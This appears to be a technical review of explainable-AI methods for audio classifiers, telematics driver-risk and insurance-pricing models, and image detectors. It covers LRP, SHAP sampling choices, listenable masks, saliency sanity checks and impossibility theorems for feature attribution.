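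None of these explanation methods suits every output. Giacomelli and colleagues mention a system that estimates a siren's direction from two microphones, with a median error of 2.5 degrees. When microphones are 20 cm apart, sound reaches one at most 0.6 milliseconds before the other, so hiding a tenth of a second of sound reveals little about how the network used that delay. To explain the estimated direction, an engineer would have to change the delay.

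### LRP, from spoken digits to street sounds

In *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) applied LRP to speech. They recorded 60 people saying the digits 0 to 9, named the resulting 30,000 clips AudioMNIST, and trained some networks on spectrograms and others on waveforms.

The spectrogram network that distinguished male from female voices relied mostly on low frequencies, according to its relevance heatmaps. Becker and colleagues suspected that it used the pitch of the voice and its first harmonics. They tested this by stretching or compressing the frequency axis until the men's voices had roughly the pitch of women's voices and vice versa. Accuracy fell from 96% to 20%, so the network usually gave the opposite answer. This is a good model for work on sirens, because the researchers used the heatmaps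 only to form a hypothesis and then tested it with altered recordings.

For the waveform network, they set 1% of the samples to zero. Accuracy on digits fell from 92.5% to 92% when the samples were chosen at random, to 85% when they were the loudest, and to 77% when they were the ones LRP scored highest. LRP therefore identified more than just loud samples, although loudness explains much of the effect. Zeroing a loud sample also creates a sudden jump in the waveform, which may itself have lowered accuracy. *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification* (2023) later extended the comparison of waveforms and log-mel spectrograms from speech to general sound events.

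*Interpreting Deep Urban Sound Classification in Driving Environment Using Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Colussi and Ntalampiras, 2021) describes a network meant for drivers with hearing loss. Colussi and Ntalampiras trained it on 8,732 street recordings of ten kinds of sound and averaged the layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) maps for each kind. The maps highlighted narrow frequency bands for sirens and horns, and low frequencies for idling engines. This matches what people hear, and Colussi and Ntalampiras take it as insight into the network.

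However, they used LRP's flat rule, which sets every weight to one when it passes relevance back, so each neuron divides its relevance equally among its inputs. They describe the result as "both model- and data-independent". If they used this rule in every layer, the network's learned weights were not used to spread the relevance. The differences between sounds may then come from the pooling layers, where some LRP programs pass all relevance to the strongest input, or from the spectrograms on which they superimposed the maps. Repeating the analysis with the epsilon rule would show whether the narrow bands for sirens depend on the network.

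### Switching segments and sources off

Mishra, Sturm and Dixon introduced SLIME (Sound LIME), which fits LIME's linear surrogate to segments of time, bands of frequency or blocks of both. They tested it on models that detect singing in music. In one test, they divided each one-second clip into ten segments, because a segment needs to last at least 100 milliseconds to be clearly audible.

One of the models, a decision tree, was right 71% of the time. The segments that SLIME scored highest often contained the start of a loud instrumental note, so Mishra and colleagues looked at two clips in which the singing and the instruments didn't overlap. In each clip, only one of the tree's top three segments contained any singing. For a random forest, two of the top three segments contained singing in one clip, and all three did in the other. Two clips are little evidence, but the same approach could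 help check whether a siren detector responds to an ambulance's engine instead of its siren.

SLIME's explanations depend heavily on what replaces a missing segment. In *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) built 656 clips, each with singing in exactly three of ten segments, and checked how often SLIME's top three segments were the ones with singing.

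| Replacement | All three correct | At least two correct |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the clip | 34% | 84% |
| Zero | 24% | 81% |
| Random noise | 18% | 80% |
| Quietest value in the clip | 7% | 63% |

Random guessing would get all three right less than 1% of the time. They group zero with the nearly silent replacements, but in a normalised log-mel spectrogram zero usually means an average level. The quietest value, which is closest to silence, did worst by far. For a siren detector, a sensible replacement would be traffic noise from a siren-free part of the same recording.

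They also found that SLIME needed at least 50,000 random samples to give stable answers. Ten segments have only 1,024 on-off combinations, so running every combination once would be quicker and would also remove the randomness.

*audioLIME* (2020) uses separated sources instead of segments. Software splits the music into tracks such as voice, drums and piano, and LIME then switches whole tracks on and off. A listener can play the track that mattered most, and overlapping sounds get separate scores. A version for street sounds would need software that separates sirens from engines, wind and speech. If some of the siren leaks into the engine track, the detector may still recognise it there, and the explanation would then wrongly attribute the detection to the engine.

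*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) checks explanations against the known times of sounds, which stand in for the correct explanation. Several black-box methods got close to perfect results in some cases after being tuned on this benchmark. However, the benchmark rewards a method for marking the whole sound, and a siren detector may need only the first second.

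*TRACE* (2026) computes Shapley values over short time windows for language models that answer questions about recordings, then measures what share of the attribution falls on the relevant sound. It also keeps the sign of each value, which can show when the right sound pushes a model toward the wrong answer. It hides windows by setting them to zero, so given the results with singing, the test may be worth repeating with another replacement.

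### Explanations that people can hear

An engineer could also use a heatmap as a filter, keeping only the highlighted parts of the spectrogram and playing the result. *Listen to Interpret* (2022) shows why this often fails. In a recording of a rooster in white noise, the map was brightest at the rooster's frequencies, but it was so smooth that much of the noise remained. The paper's method instead splits the sound into recurring spectral patterns and plays those that mattered to the classifier.

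Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, train a second network to produce the filter. Their method, L-MAC, chooses a mask M for the spectrogram X by minimising

α × L(f(M ∘ X), y) − β × L(f((1 − M) ∘ X), y) + R(M)

where y is the classifier's original answer, L is the error relative to that answer, α and β are weights, and R favours small masks. The first term keeps what the classifier needs, and the second makes the discarded part useless to it. The mask applies to the full spectrogram before the mel filters merge its frequencies. The software can therefore turn the result back into sound, borrowing the phase (the timing of each wave) from the original recording.

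L-MAC was tested on 50 kinds of everyday sound with added background noise. In 36% of clips, the classifier was more confident when it heard only the part L-MAC highlighted than when it heard the whole clip, compared with 8.5% for Grad-CAM and none for SHAP. L-MAC is trained on something close to this measure, so its large lead is unsurprising. Removing the highlighted part lowered confidence by 0.20 with L-MAC and 0.17 with Grad-CAM. Given only the part L-MAC highlighted, the classifier repeated its original answer in just 42% of clips, which is hard to reconcile with the reported average confidence loss of 1.15%.

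Listeners preferred L-MAC's explanations on average, but their preference measures only how plausible the explanations sound. Listeners can prefer a clean siren even if the detector relied on the engine noise that the filter removed. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026) tests for this problem by planting a false cue in poultry recordings and evaluating four listenable explanation methods, including a successor to L-MAC. The same test would be easy to run with sirens, for example by adding a faint hum to every training clip that contains a siren.

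### What heatmaps of a siren detector show

Giacomelli and colleagues use Score-CAM and guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, to explain the network's response to two recordings of real sirens. One is a wail that rises and falls over four to six seconds, and the other is a yelp that repeats about every half second. The maps for early layers highlight the rises, peaks and falls of the wail and the single cycles of the yelp. Those for later layers highlight longer stretches of time with little frequency detail. Giacomelli and colleagues conclude from these maps that the network has learned the patterns of sirens.

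The change between layers may simply reflect the network's architecture. By the fifth block of layers, pooling has shrunk the spectrogram to 31 time steps and two frequency bands. With only two bands, a map from that block can't follow a siren's pitch, whatever the network has learned. Each time step lasts about a third of a second, which is barely short enough to separate the yelps.

The frequency axis is also unreliable. Training on general sounds changed the detector's mel filters so that many respond to several separate frequencies. The siren's pattern therefore appears more than once in the network's own spectrogram, and a highlighted row doesn't correspond to a single pitch. The wail's strong reverberation adds to the uncertainty. For birdsong, *Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal* (2025) found that Grad-CAM often highlighted the reverberation after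 one type of song had ended.

The detector identified both sirens correctly with a confidence above 95%, so the maps can't explain its mistakes. In a simulation of live use on 1,025 clips, the detector produced 116 false alarms with an average confidence of 85% when it used windows of fixed length. Explaining those would be more useful. Listening to the clips before explaining a miss also helps, because the label may be wrong. The detector found no siren in 287 clips labelled as containing one, but when the team listened to them, 182 contained no emergency vehicle.

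*AVNet* recognises emergency vehicles from sound, video or both, and uses a dedicated internal code when a sensor is missing. An engineer could use that code to calculate a Shapley value for each sensor without substituting silence or a black image for the missing input.

### Listening for faults

*A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses gradient saliency maps in a study of faulty sounds inside electric cars. The researchers created the sounds from real recordings and synthetic faults, and asked a jury of listeners how realistic they were.

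Faults are often quiet, which is a problem for some attribution methods. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) compares four such methods on recordings of machines, not vehicles. All four concentrated on low and middle frequencies, where most of the energy was, and integrated gradients gave quiet regions almost no score. A faint whine from a bearing could matter to the model and still be missing from the attribution map. The paper checks the maps by altering one frequency band at a time and measuring the effect on the model, which would reveal such an omission.

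*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) discusses vibration data from rotating machinery. The bands highlighted on the map sometimes match a fault's known frequencies, but the map includes no reference value, so an expert usually has to judge it by eye.

An engineer can calculate how often a damaged wheel bearing should knock. If the wheel turns ten times a second and the bearing has ten balls, each with a diameter one fifth that of the circle they run on, a damaged outer ring produces about (10/2) × 10 × (1 − 1/5) = 40 knocks per second. At half the speed, the rate should fall to 20, so the highlighted knocks should be twice as far apart. Each knock can also make the housing ring at a fixed pitch, so a highlighted band that stays in place isn't necessarily wrong.

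## Telematics: explaining driver risk scores

According to *Enhancing Claim Classification with Feature Extraction from Anomaly-Detection-Derived Routine and Peculiarity Profiles* (2022), telematics data usually come from a device plugged into the car's diagnostics port or from a phone app. The summary table given to a model often has columns for speeding, phone use and road type, as well as distance, night driving and harsh braking. Most of the data come from cars with human drivers, so the score rates a person. In a self-driving car, columns such as harsh braking would mostly describe the software's driving.

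Fleet managers use driver risk scores to decide whom to coach, and insurers use them to set prices. *Nightly Automobile Claims Prediction from Telematics-Derived Features* (2022) distinguishes pay-as-you-drive policies, which cost less for people who drive fewer miles, from pay-how-you-drive policies, whose price depends on driving behavior such as braking and cornering.

### From trips to a price

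Insurers typically model claims with a generalised linear model (GLM). For the number of claims, it has the form

expected claims = T × exp(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ)

where T is the length of the policy and x₁ to xₙ are the columns of the table. If the coefficient for harsh braking is 0.02, each extra event multiplies the expected claims by exp(0.02), or about 1.02. Boosted trees can also find combinations, such as speeding that matters mainly on rural roads, without anyone specifying them in advance. But nobody can read hundreds of trees.

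Most telematics models predict only how often claims occur, as *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency-Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment* (2026) points out. To get a price, many actuaries multiply that prediction by a second model's estimate of the average cost per claim. *mSHAP* (2021) adapts SHAP to these two-part models. The motivation is partly legal, since regulators want explanations to check that prices don't discriminate unfairly.

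### Why SHAP for trees is the usual choice

TreeSHAP is well suited to explaining a price that a customer may dispute, because it is fast and its scores plus a baseline add up exactly to the model's output. Simulating a missing value is also less of a problem than in an image, because any single column can be filled with a realistic value from another driver's data.

Boosted-tree models of claim counts usually predict the logarithm of the expected claims, and SHAP divides that logarithm among the model's inputs. A SHAP value of 0.18 for night driving therefore multiplies the expected claims by about 1.2, which adds €40 to a €200 premium but €120 to a €600 premium.

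To rank factors across a whole portfolio, analysts usually average the absolute scores in each column. This favours columns that affect everyone a little over columns that affect a few people a lot. Suppose phone use adds €300 to a premium, and 2% of drivers use their phones while driving. Relative to the average premium, the phone column scores +€294 for those drivers and −€6 for everyone else, so its average absolute score is about €12. A distance column that moves every premium up or down by €20 would average €20 and rank higher.

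LIME can explain the same table, but its results can differ sharply from SHAP's. Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026), in *From Explaining to Enabling*, applied both methods to a flood-insurance customer whose predicted loss was 40% of the insured value. LIME gave by far its largest weight, +0.19, to the house's crawlspace. SHAP gave the crawlspace +0.02 and the column for "no basement" −0.04, so together the two slightly lowered the prediction. The methods start from different reference values, and the software had split basement type into several yes-or-no columns. Road type in a trip table would have the same problem.

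A readable model makes a separate explanation method largely unnecessary. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert, 2025) tests a model that adds up one learned curve per column and some effects for pairs of columns. If speeding and night driving together add €20 beyond their separate effects, this model shows the €20 as an effect of the pair, whereas SHAP would normally give €10 to each. LocalGLMnet (Richman and Wüthrich, 2023) keeps the form of a generalized linear model (GLM) but uses a neural network to set the coefficients for each driver. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) cites LocalGLMnet and proposes another network designed to be readable. These models show which columns they use, but someone still has to decide how to treat correlated columns.

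### Speeding and night driving

Suppose an insurer's model sets a premium of €600 for drivers who speed and €400 for everyone else. The drivers who speed are exactly those who drive at night, but the model ignores night driving. Half the drivers speed, so the average premium is €500. For a driver who speeds, SHAP explains the €100 above this average.

| Known about the driver | Independent sampling | Conditional sampling |
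|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €500 | €500 |
| Speeds | €600 | €600 |
| Drives at night | €500 | €600 |
| Both | €600 | €600 |
| Score for speeding | +€100 | +€50 |
| Score for night driving | €0 | +€50 |

The two methods differ only when night driving is known and speeding is not. Independent sampling then averages over all drivers, half of whom speed, while conditional sampling averages over night drivers, all of whom speed.

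Independent sampling shows what the model uses, while conditional sampling shows what we can infer from a fact about the driver. For example, anyone who knows that a driver goes out at night can predict a premium of €600.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an example with the same structure to argue for independent sampling. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite view for risk management, because independent sampling creates impossible drivers, in this case people who speed but never drive at night. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the purpose, which seems right.

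Conditional scores also depend on which columns the analyst includes. If a third column always goes with speeding, each of the three gets €33, even though the driver and the model haven't changed. Chen and colleagues saw this effect in health data, where adding body mass index, which the model didn't use, lowered the scores of the other features.

A weakness of independent scores is that they can differ between models that set identical premiums. In this example, charging for night driving instead of speeding would leave every driver's premium unchanged, but night driving would score +€100 and speeding zero. Tree software may choose more or less arbitrarily between two columns that carry the same information, so retraining could change a driver's explanation without changing the price.

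Independent sampling still seems better for explaining a price to a customer. Conditional sampling can help a regulator check whether prices track something the insurer is not allowed to use, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis could do this too. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent TreeSHAP releases use independent sampling by default. The older variant would also give night driving zero here, because no tree splits on it.

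### What the studies found

In *Using contextual data to predict risky driving events*, Masello, Castignani and colleagues (2023) trained boosted trees and random forests on 77,859 km of driving to predict near-misses, speeding and distraction. Speed limit, temperature, wind speed, traffic and road slope were among the top ten factors in the SHAP rankings for most of these events. Low speed limits raised the predicted frequency of speeding and of unlocking a phone.

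Much of the same team then predicted insurance claims in *Predictive Modeling for Driver Insurance Premium Calculation Using Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Masello, Sheehan and colleagues, 2025). They used a year of data from 354 commercial drivers in Ireland, condensing 287,511 trips into 12,528 weekly rows. The drivers had only 62 at-fault claims between them in two years.

With claims from only 56 of the 354 drivers, the models ranked drivers little better than guessing would. XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, reached an AUROC of 0.58 with all columns and 0.61 without the driving context and the warnings from driver-assistance cameras. Including those columns lowered XGBoost's log loss, which measures how wrong the predicted probabilities are, from 0.59 to 0.51. But giving every driver the average claim probability would do better, at about 0.44, if all drivers counted equally. The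 rare claims were given extra weight in training, which probably made the predicted probabilities too high.

According to SHAP, the driver behaviours that most directly raised XGBoost's predictions were tailgating, fatigue and lane departures. Rural roads, distance and congestion also raised them. Harsh acceleration lowered the predictions, and smoking and inattention tended to lower them too. Masello and colleagues suggest that harsh acceleration may reflect the skill of professional drivers. The claims cover two years and the driving data only one, so some drivers may instead have crashed first and driven more gently afterwards. The team's Poisson GLM gave inattention a small positive coefficient, so its direction differs between the two models.

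The SHAP results also come from the training data, which XGBoost may have partly memorised. XGBoost's average weekly premium was €9.47 for training drivers and €3.85 for held-out drivers, while the GLM's averages were €5.87 and €5.90. Computing SHAP on the held-out drivers would better show which patterns carry over to new customers.

The effect of temperature on a driver's risk score can depend on which outcome the model predicts. Cold weather lowered the predicted frequency of harsh manoeuvres in the 2023 study, while warm weather tended to lower the predicted probability of a claim in the 2025 study. A fleet that scores drivers by harsh manoeuvres might therefore rate winter driving as safer, although the claims model's results suggest the opposite.

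*Real-Time Driver Safety Scoring Through Inverse Crash Probability Modeling* (2026) applies TreeSHAP to a random forest with 64 features. At the default threshold, 94.1% of the model's crash predictions are correct, and the model identifies 48.0% of the crash cases. Random guessing has an average precision of 0.5, which suggests that about half of the test cases are crashes. If only one case in 1,000 were a crash and the error rates stayed the same, only about 1.6% of crash predictions would be correct.

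The mix of cases also affects the explanations. SHAP compares each prediction with the average prediction, which is probably near 50% if half the cases are crashes. An ordinary trip could then get large scores for safety merely because it doesn't resemble a crash. A driver would learn more from a comparison with other ordinary trips.

### What a driver is legally owed

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, sets out what explanation people can demand of such decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The scoring company told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and disclosed a score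 that suggested her credit was very good.

The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. For this kind of profiling, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company considers the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

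The same right would apply to a fully automated car premium if it affected the driver significantly enough, a question the Court didn't have to decide. Fernandes Machado and Huang note that the EU AI Act's high-risk rules on insurance pricing cover only life and health insurance, so the GDPR matters more for drivers.

The Court didn't prescribe SHAP or any other method. In the speeding example, a score of +€50 for night driving would be a poor explanation because the model never used that column. A score of +€100 for speeding at least identifies the right data. The statement "Without speeding, your premium would be €400" comes closest to what the Court suggested.

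### Why an attribution is not advice

SHAP gives speeding a score of +€100 because it compares the driver with the average, but a driver who stopped speeding would save €200. The conditional score for night driving is even more misleading, because a driver who stopped driving at night but still sped by day would save nothing.

Chen and colleagues tested SHAP as a guide for loan applicants. They set each applicant's highest-scored features to the average, one after another, and measured the predicted risk of default. The predicted risk fell much faster when they chose features by independent scores than by conditional ones. This is unsurprising because their model was linear, so a feature's independent score equals the change in the prediction from setting that feature to the average. The features included age, which applicants can't change.

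Fernandes Machado and Huang instead search directly for small changes that would lower the prediction, using only things a driver can control. They used 98,058 synthetic policies that imitate a Canadian insurance programme, and a Poisson GLM. For one driver with a predicted 0.22 claims a year, the target was 0.20:

| Change | Predicted claims per year | Upper bound at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
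| None | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| No extreme acceleration | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| No extreme acceleration or braking | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| No rush-hour driving or extreme braking | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Morning instead of evening rush hour, no extreme acceleration or braking | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Each of the four changes brings the model's prediction within the target, but only the last two also keep the upper bound within it. Across 1,000 drivers, 0.2% to 3.8% of the suggested changes passed this stricter test, depending on the search method. The test concerns the claims a driver later makes, which depend heavily on luck, so gentler driving could still lower the underlying risk even if a suggested change fails the test.

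A suggestion that passes may still not prevent crashes. Fernandes Machado and Huang acknowledge that their advice assumes a causal link they haven't checked. Hard braking can help a model identify drivers who follow too closely, but braking hard for a child in the road prevents a crash. In the GLM that Masello and colleagues fitted, each harsh acceleration multiplied the expected claims by 0.96. If this relationship were causal, drivers could cut their expected claims by about a third by accelerating harshly ten more times a week.

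Masello and colleagues also describe a study of 9,879 vehicles in China that used SHAP to give policyholders personal feedback on their driving. An insurer could test whether such feedback prevents crashes by giving it to a random half of its drivers and comparing the two halves' later claims.

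## Heatmaps that do not reflect the model

Some heatmap methods for neural networks produce nearly the same picture whether the network has learned to recognise pedestrians or has learned nothing. TreeSHAP's scores at least describe the model that sets the driver's premium, because TreeSHAP computes them from that model's trees.

### Scrambling the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this with two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one, they replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and recomputed the heatmap at each step. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Neither network contains useful information about the objects, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a properly trained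 one.

The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Those from guided backpropagation, which was popular for its crisp pictures, barely changed no matter how many layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed. Giacomelli and colleagues used guided backpropagation on their siren detector, so their maps may partly show the spectrogram rather than what the network learned from it.

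The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depend on whether one considers the signs of the scores. In a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible even with several blocks of layers randomised. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. Many programs hide this change because they colour a heatmap by the size of the scores and ignore the sign. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input, and a photograph multiplied by random numbers is still recognisable.

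Adebayo and colleagues explain why many heatmaps look like edge drawings with a tiny network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. On an evenly lit road, they are all active or all inactive, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At the edge of a pedestrian, some are active and some aren't, so the outline stands out even if the filter is random. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced pictures much like those from guided backpropagation. An engineer who expects the model to rely on the pedestrian will easily take such an outline as confirmation.

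### How much the test depends on the picture

These tests changed how researchers choose methods, but later work has weakened some of the conclusions drawn from them. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that when an image shows a handwritten digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing in it. A trained network should rely on the digit, and a random one can hardly respond to anything else. Both heatmaps may therefore be right, in which case their similarity can't be used to judge the method.

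They therefore designed tasks where the maps ought to differ. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for an untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation.

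Their evidence is mostly example maps judged by eye. They also compared whole networks, so the maps could have changed because of the early layers without depending on the last ones. For driving, their objection probably matters most when the image is a crop around a single pedestrian, because a full street scene has many other things a random network could highlight.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise how researchers score the test. The usual score is SSIM, which measures the structural similarity between images, and a lower value counts as better. Two maps of pure noise have almost no similarity, so a method that outputs noise scores very well.

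Randomising the later layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. Suppose one group of neurons responds ten times as strongly as another group of the same size, and both feed into a neuron with random weights. If the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more. Regions that produced strong responses before randomisation therefore tend to dominate afterwards. Some networks have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past its weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single late layer in one such network, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should stay similar too.

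They recommend the test only as a pass-or-fail check of whether the weights affect the map, not for ranking methods. This seems right, and newer versions of the test also avoid some of the problems. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains Earth-system models, randomises the weights with five different seeds and also compares each explanation with the input itself. That comparison would have picked up the outline of the bird directly. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses a version that measures how much more complex the map becomes after randomisation. Pure noise gains nothing in this version because its complexity stays about the same.

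### Sanity checks on detectors

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues applied both tests to detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023). For the weight test, they used 15 images and three detectors trained on COCO. They explained the predicted class and box coordinates with guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image.

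The maps from the randomised detectors were judged by eye on six criteria, such as whether the map looked like the output of an edge detector, showed artefacts or had changed in texture. Each criterion scored +1 or −1, and a method got one extra point if it did well on at least one of them, so the maximum score was 7.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
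| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Adding SmoothGrad didn't change any of the scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that explainability depends more on the detector than on the method, and that EfficientDet is the easiest of the three to explain.

The EfficientDet result is weaker than it looks. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet has none, so guided backpropagation's score of 7 is really for the plain gradient, which had already passed the test on classifiers. The maps from the randomised EfficientDet were also mostly noise, and noisy maps score well in this test whether or not the original map was faithful.

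The visual scores and SSIM also lead to different verdicts. Padmanabhan and colleagues write that all methods pass the weight test on all detectors, based on SSIM and the visible changes. Yet elsewhere they say that Faster R-CNN fails it with guided backpropagation. SSIM was relatively high there because a checkerboard pattern covered the maps, although the pattern had shifted across the image. Both measures still ranked this combination worst.

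They ran the label test on only one detector, an SSD trained to find marine debris in sonar images. All methods passed, but for some objects only the texture and strength of the map changed. The study can't settle which detectors are explainable, because one test used only 15 images and the other a single detector. But it does give a carmaker good reason to run the test on its own detector, separately for each class, instead of relying on results for classifiers.

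### Rules that lose the last layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) gives a mathematical reason why some backpropagation methods ignore the later layers. Many of these methods pass back only positive relevance. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a non-negative matrix, and multiplying by many such matrices tends to produce the same pattern whatever the starting relevance.

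Suppose a network has one output for "pedestrian" and one for "cyclist", and every layer has two neurons. Each neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 30% to the other neuron in that layer. If all the relevance starts at "pedestrian", the split is 0.70 to 0.30 after one layer and 0.505 to 0.495 after five. If it starts at "cyclist", the split after five layers is 0.495 to 0.505. The two explanations are almost the same, although they are supposed to explain different classes.

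Negative relevance can prevent this. If each neuron instead passes on 130% and −30%, the total stays the same, but after five layers the pedestrian's scores are 5.74 and −4.74 and the cyclist's are the reverse. The scores still differ between the classes, though such large opposing scores can also make a heatmap noisy.

Sixt and colleagues found the problem in the version of LRP that passes on only positive contributions. On one photograph, its maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical. A common variant that gives positive contributions twice the weight of negative ones had the same problem. The epsilon rule didn't, since in ReLU networks it amounts to gradient times input. The gamma rule approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows, so large values of γ may cause the same problem. DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference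 input, avoids the problem because it lets positive and negative relevance mix. Guided backpropagation loses information from the later layers for a different reason, which is that it sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU. According to Adebayo and colleagues, earlier theoretical work suggests that it partly reconstructs the input image.

Binder and colleagues nevertheless found that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did better than gradient methods at identifying regions whose removal lowers the class score. Both findings can be true because the photographs they used usually show one main object, which a map can highlight even if it ignores the class. In a street scene, such a map for a cyclist could highlight the pedestrian beside them. An engineer can check for this without randomising anything, by comparing the heatmaps for two classes or two boxes in the same frame.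 *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* includes a similar comparison between classes.

### Shifting the input

A heatmap can also change when the model's behaviour doesn't. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) took a network that reads pixel values from 0 to 1 and made a copy that reads the same images as values from −1 to 0. They adjusted the copy's first-layer biases to cancel the shift, so both networks gave the same output for every image.

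For the earlier neuron, max(0, 2a + b − 1), subtracting 1 from both inputs turns a = b = 1 into a = b = 0, and adjusting the bias to compensate gives max(0, 2a + b + 2). The output is still 2 and the gradient is still (2, 1). But gradient times input now gives (0, 0) instead of (2, 1), and the epsilon rule assigns all the relevance to the bias. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives (0, 0), because the input and the baseline are now the same. If the baseline moves to −1 along with the data, the scores are 4/3 and 2/3 as before.

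Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern with handwritten digits. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks. Guided backpropagation therefore passes this test, despite its trouble with random weights. Gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave different maps for the two networks.

One could argue that the scores changed because the comparison did, since zero means black in the first network and white in the second. It is therefore safer to state the baseline in physical terms, such as a black image or a speed of 60 km/h. Kindermans and colleagues also showed that someone can deliberately manipulate explanations to mislead people.

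### Questions that a complete attribution cannot answer

An engineer may not be able to answer their question from an attribution, even one computed correctly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

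The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of interest, as a black baseline usually does. It also assumes that the possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line segments elsewhere, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can do.

Suppose a detector's confidence depends only on the brightness of a pedestrian's coat, which is 100 on a scale from 0 to 255. Here are two possible detectors:

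| Coat brightness | Confidence, detector A | Confidence, detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 80 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 100 (actual) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 120 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

Completeness requires the coat's score to be 0.60 for both detectors, the full rise in confidence from the baseline. Yet a slightly brighter coat would raise detector A's confidence and lower detector B's. If detector A's confidence at zero brightness were changed to 0.20, with no change near 100, its score would fall to 0.40. The score therefore depends on the detector's confidence for a black coat, which may be irrelevant to the question.

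Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can construct such a model for any score and any behaviour near the input. Someone who has only the score therefore can't guarantee doing better than a coin flip at telling whether the model's output rises or falls as the feature increases, or whether the model reacts to small changes in the feature at all. An engineer looking for a spurious cue wants to know the latter.

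This is a worst case over all models that meet the assumptions, and explanation methods might do better on trained networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but were also close to guessing on images. The image result is less relevant to driving because the features were single pixels, and one pixel rarely has much effect. The experiment would be worth repeating with whole patches or objects.

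Attribution methods are still useful in many cases despite the theorem. In the example, a score of 0.60 correctly describes what would happen if the coat were black. For a linear model, all the usual methods give the right direction. The plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, and the theorem does not apply to it because it isn't complete.

For larger changes, the engineer can test the model directly. To find out whether the detector would miss the pedestrian in a darker coat, they can darken the coat in steps and record the detector's confidence at each step. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs such testing takes if the output can't change faster than the input. Suppose the engineer wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by at least 1%. By their formula, five random changes to a single feature have a 92% chance of detecting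 this. For ten pixels that can change together, a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 runs, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Direct testing is therefore best for checking a specific suspicion.

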